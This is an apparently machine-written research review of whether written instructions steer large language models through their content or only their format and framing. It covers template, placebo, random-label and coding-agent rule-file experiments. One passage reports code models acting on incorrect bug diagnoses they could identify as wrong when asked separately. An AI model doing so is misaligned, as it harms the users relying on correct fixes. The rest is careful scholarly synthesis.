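# Context priming in large language models: do instructions work through format and framing or through their content?

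## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Context priming is a hypothesis about why written instructions change what large language models do. A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding assistants such as Claude Code run on these models, and developers steer them with instructions in ordinary language. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* that Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63.8% of a set of programming tasks with expert-curated rules, 63.8% with rule files drawn at random from public projects, and 50.0% with no rules. This result casts doubt on developers' natural assumption that a good instruction helps more than a poor one. The researchers propose that the rules helped mainly because the presence of structured text prompted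 the agent to work more carefully. If so, much of the effort people put into wording their instructions is wasted.

### Prompts, instruction files and skills

A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. Software first cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes a score z(v) for every token v in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

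p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over all tokens u.

The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. Every score depends on all the text so far, so the question, the instructions, the examples and even the blank lines can affect each choice. It is therefore not surprising that irrelevant text has some effect. Only experiments can show how large that effect is and how it compares with the effect of a relevant instruction.

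A prompt can also include examples of a task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used the term in-context learning for how a model adapts to a task from a description or a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers fixed by training). They typically gave their model, GPT-3, which is now long out of date, between 10 and 100 examples. They left open whether such a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. This matters here because many different wordings could probably call up a familiar task, but not convey a new one.

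Some prompt text stays in place from one request to the next. A developer puts a system prompt before the user's messages and keeps it there for the whole conversation. A coding agent, a model that can also open files and run commands, usually loads an instruction file as well, with a name such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. More than 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, an open format whose sample file includes the command that runs the tests and a preference for single quotes. Anthropic explains in its documentation that Claude Code, its coding agent, receives CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, and that the file is context, not "enforced configuration". The agent can therefore fail to follow the file, which affects the model the same way the rest of the prompt does, by shifting the probabilities of the next tokens.

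A skill is a packaged guide to some kind of work, usually a Markdown file (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists). Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a design in which the system prompt holds only each skill's name and a short description, and the agent opens the full guide when it seems relevant to a task. Experimenters sometimes put the whole guide into the prompt instead, so the agent doesn't have to choose whether to open it.

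### Two senses of "priming"

Psychologists use "priming" for the influence of an earlier exposure on a later response, usually without the person intending it. For example, someone who has just read "doctor" recognises "nurse" more quickly. Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) note in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* that researchers have replicated word effects of this kind many times. The human finding closest to context priming has been harder to replicate. A 2001 experiment reported that people who found words such as "win" and "strive" in one puzzle then did better on further puzzles. Harris and colleagues repeated it and analysed 98 participants. Those who had seen the achievement words found 17.8 words on average, against 19.4 for the rest. This difference was the opposite of the reported effect and small enough that chance could easily produce it.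 A second attempt, with 66 people and a five-minute delay that was supposed to strengthen the effect, also found no effect.

These failures come from studies of people, so they don't count against context priming in language models, but they do mean that the name "priming" lends the hypothesis no support. Researchers have also begun to run psychologists' priming experiments on models. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), for example, compares versions of LLaMA 3 with people.

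Machine learning researchers used the word "priming" well before the idea of context priming appeared. Kumar and Talukdar (2021), in *Reordering Examples Helps during Priming-based Few-Shot Learning*, call the task descriptions and examples that come before a question "priming text", and Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, treat priming as another name for in-context learning. This usage describes where text appears in the prompt and implies nothing about whether its content matters, though people normally choose examples because they expect their content to matter. Context priming takes its meaning from psychology. On this view, an instruction acts more as a cue that changes how the model works in general than as a message that conveys content.

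### Format, framing and content

The hypothesis requires distinguishing what an instruction says from everything else about it. For example, one instruction in Anthropic's documentation tells an agent to run a project's tests before it commits its changes (saves them to the project's history).

| What changes | The instruction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | `Run npm test before committing` |
| Format | `- **Run npm test before committing**` |
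| Framing | `URGENT, from the lead engineer: Run npm test before committing` |
| Content | `Run npm test after committing` |

Content is the facts, tasks and constraints that a competent reader would take from the instruction. Format is the layout with the wording held fixed, which covers separators, spacing, capitals, headings, order and the choice between notations such as Markdown and JSON. Framing covers cues about how to take the instruction, such as tone, urgency, claimed authority or a label like "Evidence:", while the task stays the same. As the last row of the table shows, changing a single word can change the content while hardly altering the look of the page.

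The boundaries between format, framing and content are not always sharp. Reordering a list of independent rules changes only the format, but reordering the steps of a recipe also changes the content, because the cook will do something different. A paraphrase changes the wording but not the task, and doesn't fit neatly under either format or framing. Researchers therefore use a broader term, prompt sensitivity, for how much a model's output or score changes when a prompt is altered without changing what it asks.

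Anthropic advises users to write "Run npm test before committing" instead of "Test your changes". This advice is about content, since the vaguer instruction leaves out the command and when to run it. Under a strict reading of context priming, a model should solve no more tasks with the specific instruction than with the vague one.

### Three claims under one name

Discussions of context priming tend to treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. Zhang and colleagues come close to making all three in one paper. They call the gains "largely content-independent", write that models respond to format and framing more than to meaning, and advise that "any reasonable set of on-topic instructions activates the priming effect".

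The strongest form of the claim is that content has no effect, and it is the easiest to refute. It fails if two texts with the same format and framing but different content reliably produce different results. As a claim about behaviour in general it is plainly false, because a model asked to answer in French will usually answer in French. A defender has to restrict it to a narrower outcome, such as how many programming problems an agent solves. A defender who says that instructions work "largely" through format and framing already concedes that content has some effect.

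The claim that format affects outputs more than content does is a comparison of sizes, so content could still matter a good deal even if the claim is true. Whether it is true also depends on which changes a researcher chooses to compare. Format will look dominant if the researcher tests the best and worst of fifty layouts but only two nearly identical rules. If the test instead uses two sensible layouts and a correct and a wrong instruction, content will probably look dominant. Changes of layout and changes of meaning have no common unit, so the claim is definite only for a stated range of each.

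In its strict form, context priming is the claim that any structured text on the topic brings the same gain. Instructions that meet this description are therefore interchangeable, but an off-topic text such as a shopping list might not bring that gain. A test needs a condition without added text and several structured, on-topic texts that differ in content. It also needs some text that is off topic or unstructured, to show whether topic and structure contribute anything. Even with these conditions, it is much harder to establish that the gains are equal than that they differ.

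An experiment has to vary the content of an instruction to find out whether content matters. Many studies find that small changes of layout shift a model's answers, and much of the confusion comes from wrongly inferring that content therefore has little effect. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly with the right instruction under neat headings and 70% with the same instruction as plain text. With a wrong instruction, it scores 50% and 40%. Layout changes accuracy by ten points here, and content changes it by thirty. An experiment that varied only the layout would detect the ten-point effect but provide no information about the effect of content, and this would be just as true if the layout effect were fifty points.

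### The presence effect and the content effect

The cleanest way to do that borrows the placebo from medicine. Placebo text matches an instruction in length or structure, but the relevant content is missing or replaced. Let M be whatever score the experimenter cares about, and measure it with no added text, with placebo text and with the real instruction. Then:

- presence effect = M(placebo) − M(none)
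- content effect = M(real) − M(placebo)
- total effect = M(real) − M(none) = presence effect + content effect

Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks with no instruction file, 58 with a placebo file and 60 with the real one. Of the ten-point gain, eight points come from the presence of a file and two from its content. A team that compared only the real file with no file would attribute all ten to the content. Context priming predicts this kind of result, with a clear presence effect and a content effect near zero. The two effects can also offset each other, so a useful instruction inside a distracting block of text may appear to do nothing.

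Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, apply this arithmetic to web development skills, using Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B. Their placebo is an irrelevant skill whose length is within 5% of the real one's. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, applies the same idea to small code models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and credits a text's content only if the model first does better with the text than without it, and then better than with a placebo of the same form.

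The effects always add up to the total, but what they mean depends on the placebo. The presence effect includes whatever the placebo shares with the real text, so it combines length, layout and framing. Yang and Fan point out that a skill might change behaviour merely by presenting the task as one that calls for an outside module. Placebos can also carry more content than their makers intend. An instruction file from another project may well include "run the tests", which is useful advice almost anywhere. If that file and the real one perform equally well, it could be because both contain the same good rule.

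Other placebos keep some content on purpose. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) is about models that find links between things where the data show none. The real reminder warns against such links. The placebo reminder omits the warning but still gives instructions, asking for, among other things, a clear choice in the proper format with a brief explanation, so the comparison isolates the effect of the warning. İşcan uses two placebos for a related reason: one removes the error information from a request to repair a program, and the other supplies error information from a different task.

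### Task success and compliance

The score M can measure either task success or compliance. Task success is whether the model solves the problem it was given, for example by writing code that passes a test suite. Compliance is whether it follows a particular instruction, regardless of whether that helps solve the problem. The content effect can be close to zero on one measure and very large on the other.

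Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, set up a case where a single answer counts as a success and a failure at once. They gave Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters ordinary multiple-choice questions and asked for an incorrect option. A model that picks the correct option looks accurate on a conventional scoresheet and has disobeyed. To separate the two, they took only the questions that a model answered correctly under the normal instruction, and counted how often it gave that same correct answer after the instruction had changed:

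failure rate = P(correct answer under the odd instruction | correct answer under the normal instruction)

On a set of middle-school reading-comprehension questions, the rate was 95.7% for the smallest model and 4.2% for the largest. The smallest model could do the task, but the content of the instruction had almost no effect on it, while the largest nearly always complied. Across the tasks tested, exact phrasing made the most difference for models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, the sizes at which models were starting to follow the instruction. At these sizes, sensitivity to wording accompanied a growing response to content, so it was not a sign that the models were ignoring content.

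Coding agents can show the same split. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that an instruction can make an agent run a command or follow a naming rule without changing the final task score. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents generally followed the instructions in such files but did not solve significantly more tasks. If the invented agent's real file also named a particular package manager, the tool that installs other people's code, the agent might use that tool in 10 of 100 tasks with no file, 10 with the placebo and 95 with the real file. The content effect would then be 85 points on compliance and two on task success. Someone who looked only at the tasks solved might conclude that the agent had ignored the file.

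### When two conditions score the same

The case for context priming rests on ties, such as random rules performing about as well as curated ones. A tie is weak evidence unless the experiment was large enough to detect a difference. If chance could easily have produced a difference as big as the one observed, the result is not statistically significant, and a small sample makes this likely even when the difference is real. Webson and Pavlick found that irrelevant templates worked about as well as instructive ones on older models, including T0 and GPT-3. They acknowledge in a footnote that a lack of significance does not entail "no difference", and base their argument on how small the gaps were. İşcan is stricter and states that the null results in *Form, Not Content?* are not evidence of equivalence, which the experiment did not test.

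In the invented example, with 58 and 60 tasks solved out of 100 and separate sets of tasks for the two conditions, the 95% confidence interval for the content effect runs from about −12 to +16 points. The data are therefore compatible with content having no effect, a harmful effect, or a benefit twice the size of the estimated presence effect. To argue for equality, a researcher has to fix in advance the largest difference that would be negligible and show that the whole interval lies within that margin. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take roughly 2,000 tasks per condition. Running the same tasks under both conditions usually reduces that number, because neither condition can get harder tasks by chance. However, agents also vary from one run to the next on the same task, and only repeated runs can average that out.

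## Replacing the instruction with irrelevant, misleading or random words

An experimenter can test whether an instruction's content matters by replacing it with other words in the same place in the prompt. Webson and Pavlick did this in 2021. Newer systems have since replaced every model they tested, so their scores are out of date, but researchers still cite the experiment when they ask whether language models use instructions as people do.

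### Five kinds of template

The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the first implies the second. If the premise is "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet" and the hypothesis is "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq", the right answer is no. Webson and Pavlick took most of their questions from Recognizing Textual Entailment, a collection labelled by experts. They wrote about 30 templates, which are text patterns with gaps for the premise and the hypothesis, and finished them before the evaluation so that they could not choose among them based on the results.

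An instructive template contains the real question. A moderately misleading one contains a related question that often has a different answer, and an extremely misleading one contains a question about something else. An irrelevant template adds a sentence unrelated to any language task, and a null template adds no words. The table gives median accuracies for T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to follow written instructions on many tasks, but not on this one. Answering "yes" to every question would score 52.7%.

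| Template | Example of the text between premise and hypothesis | No labelled examples | 16 labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | Are we justified in saying that | 82.3% | 83.2% |
| Moderately misleading | Can that be paraphrased as | 73.3% | 81.6% |
| Extremely misleading | Is this a sports news? | 65.0% | 80.5% |
| Irrelevant | If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds, the stock becomes too strong. | 50.9% | 82.7% |
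| Null | (nothing) | 62.3% | 75.1% |

The paper's main finding rests on results like those in the last column, where models did as well with a remark about fish stock as with a proper question. Webson and Pavlick found that instructive and irrelevant templates worked about equally well in ALBERT (235 million parameters), T5 at three sizes up to 11 billion, two sizes of T0 and GPT-3 (175 billion). They gave the smaller models between 4 and 256 labelled examples and repeated each run with four different selections. They gave the largest models 16 examples. After 32 examples, the 3-billion-parameter T0 had a median of 75.5% with instructive templates and 76.0% with irrelevant ones. ALBERT did slightly better with irrelevant templates, at 72.9% against 70.2%.

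The medians are further apart for GPT-3, at 65.3% and 61.0%. Cost and quotas limited the researchers to one selection of examples per template, but the gap of about four points may not be negligible.

### What the labelled examples supply

The researchers updated the weights of every model except GPT-3 on these examples, each paired with the right answer. GPT-3 received its 16 examples inside the prompt, also with the answers. Because the labels conveyed the task in both cases, the template added little information, and a model trained with the bonito sentence could still learn what to do.

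Without labelled examples the template has to do that work, and then its content mattered a great deal. The irrelevant templates can serve as placebo text and the null ones as the condition with no text. Subtracting the medians gives these effects, in percentage points:

| Model | Labelled examples | Presence effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 (11 billion) | 0 | −1 | +13 |
| T0 (11 billion) | 16 | +9 | 0 |
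| T0++ | 0 | −11 | +31 |
| T0++ | 16 | +8 | +1 |

After 16 labelled examples, both models show exactly the pattern that context priming predicts, but with no examples (zero shots) the pattern reverses. The −11 is doubtful because the paper's appendix lists the same two null scores for T0++ and the smallest T0, which may be a copying error, but the content effect doesn't depend on those scores. Only T0++ at zero shots showed statistically significant differences between instructive templates and every other category. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did poorly with all templates, and its instructive templates significantly outperformed only the null ones. The remaining models scored barely above chance at zero shots, so they provide no evidence on this point.

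Webson and Pavlick accept the T0++ result as a good sign but object that some absurd templates still worked too well. T0++ scored 78% with "Is that grammatically correct?", about the same as with "Are we justified in saying". Since all the hypotheses were grammatical, a model that answered the question as asked would have said yes every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ scored 72% with a complaint about English inflections but 48% with the bonito sentence. Both are irrelevant, so category medians hide a wide spread, and a researcher who tried only one of them could have reached a different conclusion depending on which it was.

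Results with the null templates show that the added text did affect the models. After 128 examples, the smaller T0 had a median of only 72% with null templates, against 83% with instructive and 82% with irrelevant ones. Much of this difference may come from punctuation. The irrelevant templates put quotation marks around the hypothesis and a question mark after it. When Webson and Pavlick removed these marks, ALBERT and T0 did substantially worse, though removing them from instructive templates did those two models no harm. ALBERT, which can also fill a blank in the middle of a text, learned nearly as fast with only a blank between the two passages as with an average instruction. The filler may therefore have helped mainly by showing where the hypothesis began and that it called for an answer, a more modest benefit than making a model work more carefully.

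Most models did significantly better with instructive templates than with at least one of the two misleading kinds. Webson and Pavlick write that this held for every model, but their significance tests detect no such gap for GPT-3 or the smallest T5. The gap was sizeable for the largest T5, which had medians of 66.8% with instructive templates and about 60% with either misleading kind. The more harmful kind varied from model to model.

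A model can also score the same with sensible and absurd instructions because it can't do the task under any instruction. On a test of what pronouns refer to, Webson and Pavlick found no significant difference between T0's scores with sensible questions, such as whether a pronoun referred to someone, and with absurd ones, such as whether it had married them. Five of the eight absurd questions produced the same accuracy, 63.46%, as we would expect if the model gave the same answer nearly every time.

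### Changing the answer words

The answer words mattered more than the template. In a second experiment, Webson and Pavlick kept the template but replaced "yes" and "no" with near-synonyms such as "agree" and "disagree", replaced them with arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog", or swapped them. With its best instructive template, ALBERT's median accuracy after 32 examples was 22.2 points lower when "yes" and "no" were swapped. T0 learned faster when it had to answer "yes" or "no" to the question "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" than when it had to answer "cat" or "dog" to the question for the actual task.

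This does not favour format over content, because a model that struggles to say "no" when it should mean yes is responding to the word's meaning. The prompt also did not explain the new meanings, so the model had to work them out from the labels. However, the models learned much more slowly with "agree" and "disagree", which a person would treat as interchangeable with "yes" and "no" here. This suggests that the models depended on particular words and not only on what the words meant.

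### The same test on people

Webson and Pavlick's argument depends on the assumption that a person would do badly with an irrelevant instruction. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on American crowd workers. They excluded 93 people who had rushed and kept data from the other 504. Each person answered one test question before seeing anything else that might reveal the task.

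For the misleading templates, the researchers chose passages for which the question as worded and the inference question had opposite answers. One premise explained that a male rabbit is a buck and a female a doe, and the hypothesis called a female rabbit a buck. A person should answer yes if asked whether the two passages share many words, but no if judging whether the premise implies the hypothesis. The researchers could therefore tell from the answer which task the person was doing. They often couldn't do this with the 2021 questions, because the same answer could be right for both tasks.

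People followed the misleading instructions. When asked whether two passages had the same meaning, they answered that question, so they scored 0% on the inference task. On the same five items, T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100%, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 60%, which means the models mostly did the inference task instead of the one they were given. Across all the misleading instructions, GPT-4 came closest to the human pattern, though its scores varied a lot between instructions.

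Irrelevant instructions had almost no effect on people. They worked out that they should judge whether the second passage followed from the first, and did about as well as people given a proper instruction. With the complaint about inflections, for example, people scored 79%, T0++ and Flan-T5 83%, GPT-4 75% and GPT-3.5 67%. Doing well despite an irrelevant instruction therefore doesn't show that a model failed to understand it, because a reader who understands that a remark about stock is irrelevant to the question has good reason to ignore it. The misleading templates are a better test because a reader who understands the instruction and tries to follow it will give a different answer.

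Even then, a model that disobeys an instruction may still have understood it. In 2021 Webson and Pavlick had already pointed out that someone might understand an instruction perfectly and choose to ignore it. They replied that models which ignored their prompts altogether would score the same with every category of prompt, and the models they tested did not. The differences in score show that the added text had some influence, but they don't settle whether the models understood the instructions they failed to follow.

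The human result also has limits, because the workers had some guidance even in the "irrelevant" condition. They knew that each page contained a yes-or-no question and that correct answers earned a bonus. The GPT models received similar information about the format in a system prompt. Webson and colleagues add that people may find inference unusually natural when given two passages and no instructions, so they might not guess another task as easily.

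A small pilot suggests that labels can override an instruction for people too. Undergraduates answered 32 questions, and some were told after each one whether their answer was correct as a judgment of inference. One student who received this feedback had been instructed to judge paraphrases, but soon stopped doing so and afterwards described the inference task quite accurately. Another student, who received no feedback, kept judging paraphrases. These are single cases, but they resemble the results for models, where 16 labelled examples nearly erased the effect of the template.

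### Empty reasons at a copying machine

Popular accounts of persuasion often cite a much older experiment as evidence that people respond to the form of a request and ignore its content. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which the researchers called "placebic" information.

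| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

For small favours, in which the stranger had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, the presence effect was 33 points and the content effect was 1 point. For big favours, the presence effect was zero and the content effect was 18 points. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script when little is at stake and consider the reason when agreeing would inconvenience them.

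The groups were far too small to support this conclusion, or the simpler one in popular books that any reason will do. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) combined the results for small and large favours and found that 37.5% of people agreed with no reason, 50% with the empty one and 62.5% with the real one. The empty reason gained 12.5 points, with a standard error of about 11. The 33-point gain for small favours comes from two groups of 15 people. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a later set of experiments, did not reproduce the result, though it used different wording. In one experiment, people were less willing to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said they felt really sick, so the reason evidently mattered to them. Langer and her colleagues replied that people are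 mindful only some of the time. The original study is therefore a weak precedent for context priming, and even in its own data the reason mattered when the favour was large.

### Random nouns in a translation prompt

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Might Not Care What You Are Saying*, replaced a smaller part of the prompt. They gave models four worked examples before each sentence to be translated. One method chose examples that shared words with the new sentence, and another chose examples with similar grammatical structure. They expected models to learn more from the examples if the prompt explained these choices, so they designed a layout called Ensemble. It put a heading such as "Examples with similar words" above the first pair and "Examples with similar syntax" above the second, and another line introduced the sentence to translate.

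In a 2025 conference paper, Tang and colleagues also tested incorrect headings in the Ensemble prompt layout. One version swapped the headings, another changed "similar" to "different", and a third used random nouns, producing headings like "examples with similar nobody". They tested XGLM and Alpaca, both with about 7 billion parameters, on 1,012 sentences in each of six translation directions between English and German, French or Russian. With the plain prompt, the models scored between 54.1 and 56.3 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. The Ensemble layout improved on those scores in most cases, whether the headings were right, wrong or nonsensical, and in one setting the random nouns produced the largest gain. Tang and colleagues concluded that format matters more than description.

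Next they tested the random nouns with Alpaca, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on nine benchmarks covering common-sense questions, logic, arithmetic and recognising unanswerable questions. When the examples included written-out reasoning, the Ensemble layout matched or beat the plain one in 25 of 27 comparisons. GPT-3.5 did not improve significantly with it, so the benefit was largely confined to small models. Llama 2 did very badly with it on two benchmarks, answering most of the questions about logical fallacies with confused emojis.

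These comparisons measure only the presence effect. The examples were selected at random, so no heading could have described them accurately, and Tang and colleagues did not test meaningful headings. The results on the nine benchmarks therefore extend the finding that the layout can help, but they don't show whether better descriptions would have helped more.

The translation experiments, which did vary the descriptions, also tested reduced layouts: one heading with a random noun, one that just said "Examples:", and no headings, with only the closing line left. On XGLM, only the full layout improved on the plain prompt. On Alpaca, the reduced versions helped less than the full layout in more than half of the cases. The gain depended on a particular arrangement, which supports the claim about format but fits poorly with the idea that any structured text would work.

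The researchers also compared attention weights, which set how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. They reasoned that a model that used the meaning of the headings would give more weight to "words" and "syntax" than to random nouns. The models mostly did not. In XGLM, the position where the translation starts gave more weight to the first meaningful noun in the early layers, but more to the random noun in the deeper ones. This is weak evidence either way, because an attention weight measures how much information a model takes from a token, not what that information is. Two nouns can therefore receive the same weight and have different effects. Averaging over all the attention heads, the parallel units that compute these weights, could also hide a few that respond strongly to meaning.

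The main difficulty is that the replaced words didn't matter to the task. They described how someone had selected the examples, and the model could read the examples themselves. Every version of the prompt still contained the instruction to translate, the correct translations and the new sentence. A human translator would also ignore "examples with similar nobody". The experiment shows that small models of that period gained from a layout even when its headings were nonsense, but it gives no reason to think they would have coped with nonsense in place of "translate into German". Min and colleagues' 2022 experiment with random labels changed the answers in the worked examples, which are closer to the task itself.

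### Newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun Webson and Pavlick's templates on models from 2025 or 2026. In *Spurious Prompts*, the closest recent work on irrelevant prompts, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for unrelated system prompts that raise a model's score. One model wrote candidates built on a persona, a ritual or a tone of voice, and a filter rejected any that used words connected with the task. The search tested 24 candidates, rewrote the best five into 24 new ones, and repeated this for three rounds before a final check on fresh questions.

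Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% across seven benchmarks with the winning spurious prompts. It averaged 60.1% with the best of seven general-purpose prompts, such as requests to reason step by step, and 68.0% with PromptWizard, a program that tailors prompts to each benchmark. On the other three models (Qwen3.5-0.8B, a Llama model and one from the Allen Institute for AI), the spurious prompts came within about a point of the best alternative.

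The need for a search is evidence against the strict version of context priming, even though such results look like strong support for it. If irrelevant prompts were interchangeable, picking the best of nearly a hundred would be pointless. Batorski and colleagues also found that success depended on idiosyncratic combinations of model, benchmark and prompt. Their main comparison includes neither an empty system prompt nor an irrelevant one chosen at random, so it doesn't measure the presence effect of ordinary irrelevant text. Some of the advantage may have little to do with reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B solved 47% to 83% of a set of grade-school arithmetic problems with the general-purpose prompts and 92% with the spurious ones, which were required to include an instruction to answer the question directly. A prompt could produce a gain like that merely by keeping answers short and easy to score.

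Some of the prompts also had relevant meaning. In another experiment, the researchers wanted models to choose option A regardless of the question, and prompts about primacy achieved this more often than the instruction "Always pick the first answer". To get wrong answers, they had the generator write prompts that evoked misdirection. These prompts don't name the task, but their themes suggest the desired behaviour, so their content may influence the models through association.

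Recent evidence on misleading instructions is more direct. Farajidizaji and Raina, who told Qwen3.5 models to choose wrong options, found a similar shift with size on two sets of science questions. The smallest model still chose the correct option in 80% and 71% of cases, and the largest in about 1%. They also asked for the opposite of a text's sentiment and for twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. Larger models generally complied more on these tasks too, though on one arithmetic set the 27-billion-parameter model gave the ordinary answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter one.

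Larger models can also follow an instruction too readily. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) studied five code models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and GLM-5, by giving them correct or incorrect diagnoses of what was wrong with a program. All five passed the most tests with a correct diagnosis. With an incorrect one, they did worse than when they had to think the problem through unaided. Unlike T0++, which often carried on with the inference task whatever the instruction in the template, these models acted on the diagnosis they were given, even though they usually recognised an incorrect one as wrong when asked to judge it separately.

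## Corrupting the worked examples in a prompt

Another test keeps the instruction intact and corrupts the worked examples that come with it. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the correct answers in such examples with random ones, and most models did almost as well as before. This looks like strong support for context priming, since a wrong example has the same form as a right one, but later experiments found that the result holds for some models and tasks and fails badly for others.

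### Random labels

Each example paired a text with its label, the correct answer. Min and colleagues kept the 16 example texts in each prompt but replaced their labels with ones drawn at random, with every possible label equally likely. They tested six now-outdated models: GPT-2 Large and MetaICL (774 million parameters each), GPT-J (6 billion), two fairseq models (6.7 and 13 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion). MetaICL is GPT-2 Large with extra training in using examples from a prompt. The 26 datasets covered tasks including sentiment, paraphrase, hate speech and multiple-choice questions, but Min and colleagues tested the two largest models on only six datasets.

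The researchers obtained answers in two ways. If x is the new text and y a possible label, then:

- the direct method picks the y with the highest P(y | examples, x)
- the channel method picks the y with the highest P(x | examples, y)

The direct method compares how probable each label is after the text, and the channel method compares how probable the text is after each label.

Replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones lowered nearly all models' scores by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification (sorting texts into categories) and 1.7 on multiple choice. MetaICL lost less than one point. Examples could help even when all their labels were wrong. GPT-J still kept 97% of its gain from examples on multiple-choice tasks, although it did nearly 10% worse on classification than with correct labels.

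An invented prompt about restaurant reviews shows why random labels might do so little harm.

| Labels | Examples in the prompt | What a model can learn from them |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Delicious soup → positive; Cold and overpriced → negative; Friendly waiters → positive | The texts are restaurant reviews, the answers are "positive" and "negative", an answer follows each review, and praise counts as positive |
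| Random | Delicious soup → negative; Cold and overpriced → negative; Friendly waiters → positive | All of this except that praise counts as positive |
| Missing | Delicious soup; Cold and overpriced; Friendly waiters | The texts are restaurant reviews |

If the next review is "Lovely terrace", the random labels still show that the task is to judge sentiment, and the model learned in training to associate "lovely" with "positive". Without labels, the task could just as well be to continue the list.

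Min and colleagues then removed the other kinds of information separately, using GPT-J and MetaICL on nine datasets. To test the distribution of the input text, they replaced the example texts with random sentences from an unrelated source. Performance fell by 3 to 16 points, except for MetaICL with the direct method. To test the label space (the set of possible answers), they used random English words as labels. Performance fell by 5 to 16 points with the direct method, but by at most 2 with the channel method, which doesn't have to produce a label. Finally, they listed only the texts or only the labels, and the examples then helped little or made performance worse. When texts and labels were still paired, much of the benefit could remain even if their contents were changed. MetaICL kept 95% of its gain on classification when random sentences were paired with random labels from the right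 set.

The paper calls this pairing the "format", but its experiments varied content as well as layout. A reader learns from the words "positive" and "negative" that the task is about sentiment, and from the reviews that it is about restaurants. Random labels remove only the link between each text and its answer, so much of the content remains. The small drop is evidence that this link added little on these tasks, and the losses from unrelated texts and unrelated label words suggest that other content mattered more.

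### When correct labels matter

Averages also hid large differences between tasks. Min and colleagues reported that GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, examined such differences on 17 classification datasets, mainly with GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. They varied the percentage s of correct labels and fitted a straight line to accuracy y:

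y = β₀ + β₁s

In their own setup, the slope β₁, which measures how much accuracy changes per point of label correctness, averaged as much as 0.309. At that rate, going from all correct labels to all wrong ones would lower accuracy by about 31 points. The slope was slightly negative on some datasets and reached 0.815 on a hate speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels.

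Part of this effect comes from how often each label appears. If most texts in a dataset are harmless, changing the labels also changes how often "hate" appears among the examples, which can influence the answer by itself. When the researchers used equal numbers of each label on the unbalanced datasets, the average slope was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX. They also found that the models could hardly do the tasks with slopes below 0.1. Including such tasks in an average makes correct labels look less important than they are for tasks the models can do.

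Yoo and colleagues also measured how much of the gain from examples depends on correct labels:

(accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no examples)

With random labels as the placebo, this ratio is the content effect divided by the total effect. It fell when the prompt described the task in more detail. Conversely, labelled examples made the instruction nearly redundant in Webson and Pavlick's experiment. In both cases, the content of one part of the prompt seemed unimportant when another part supplied the same information.

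Performance also depends on which labels are wrong. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared two equally accurate sets of labels in long prompts for Llama models. Model-generated labels worked substantially better than labels with randomly placed errors, perhaps because a model's own errors fit better with how it understands the task.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

Consistently reversed labels give a model a wrong rule to learn, whereas random labels give it no rule. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels, as if every good restaurant review were "negative" and every bad one "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that normally got 80% right would fall to 20% if it reversed every answer.

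When the labels in the examples were reversed, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the reversed answer more than three-quarters of the time. Small models hardly changed their answers, and no GPT-3 model, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell clearly below chance. When the labels were replaced with "foo" and "bar", small models lost much of their accuracy and large ones lost little. On Recognizing Textual Entailment, Google's PaLM stayed near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters but did much better at 540 billion.

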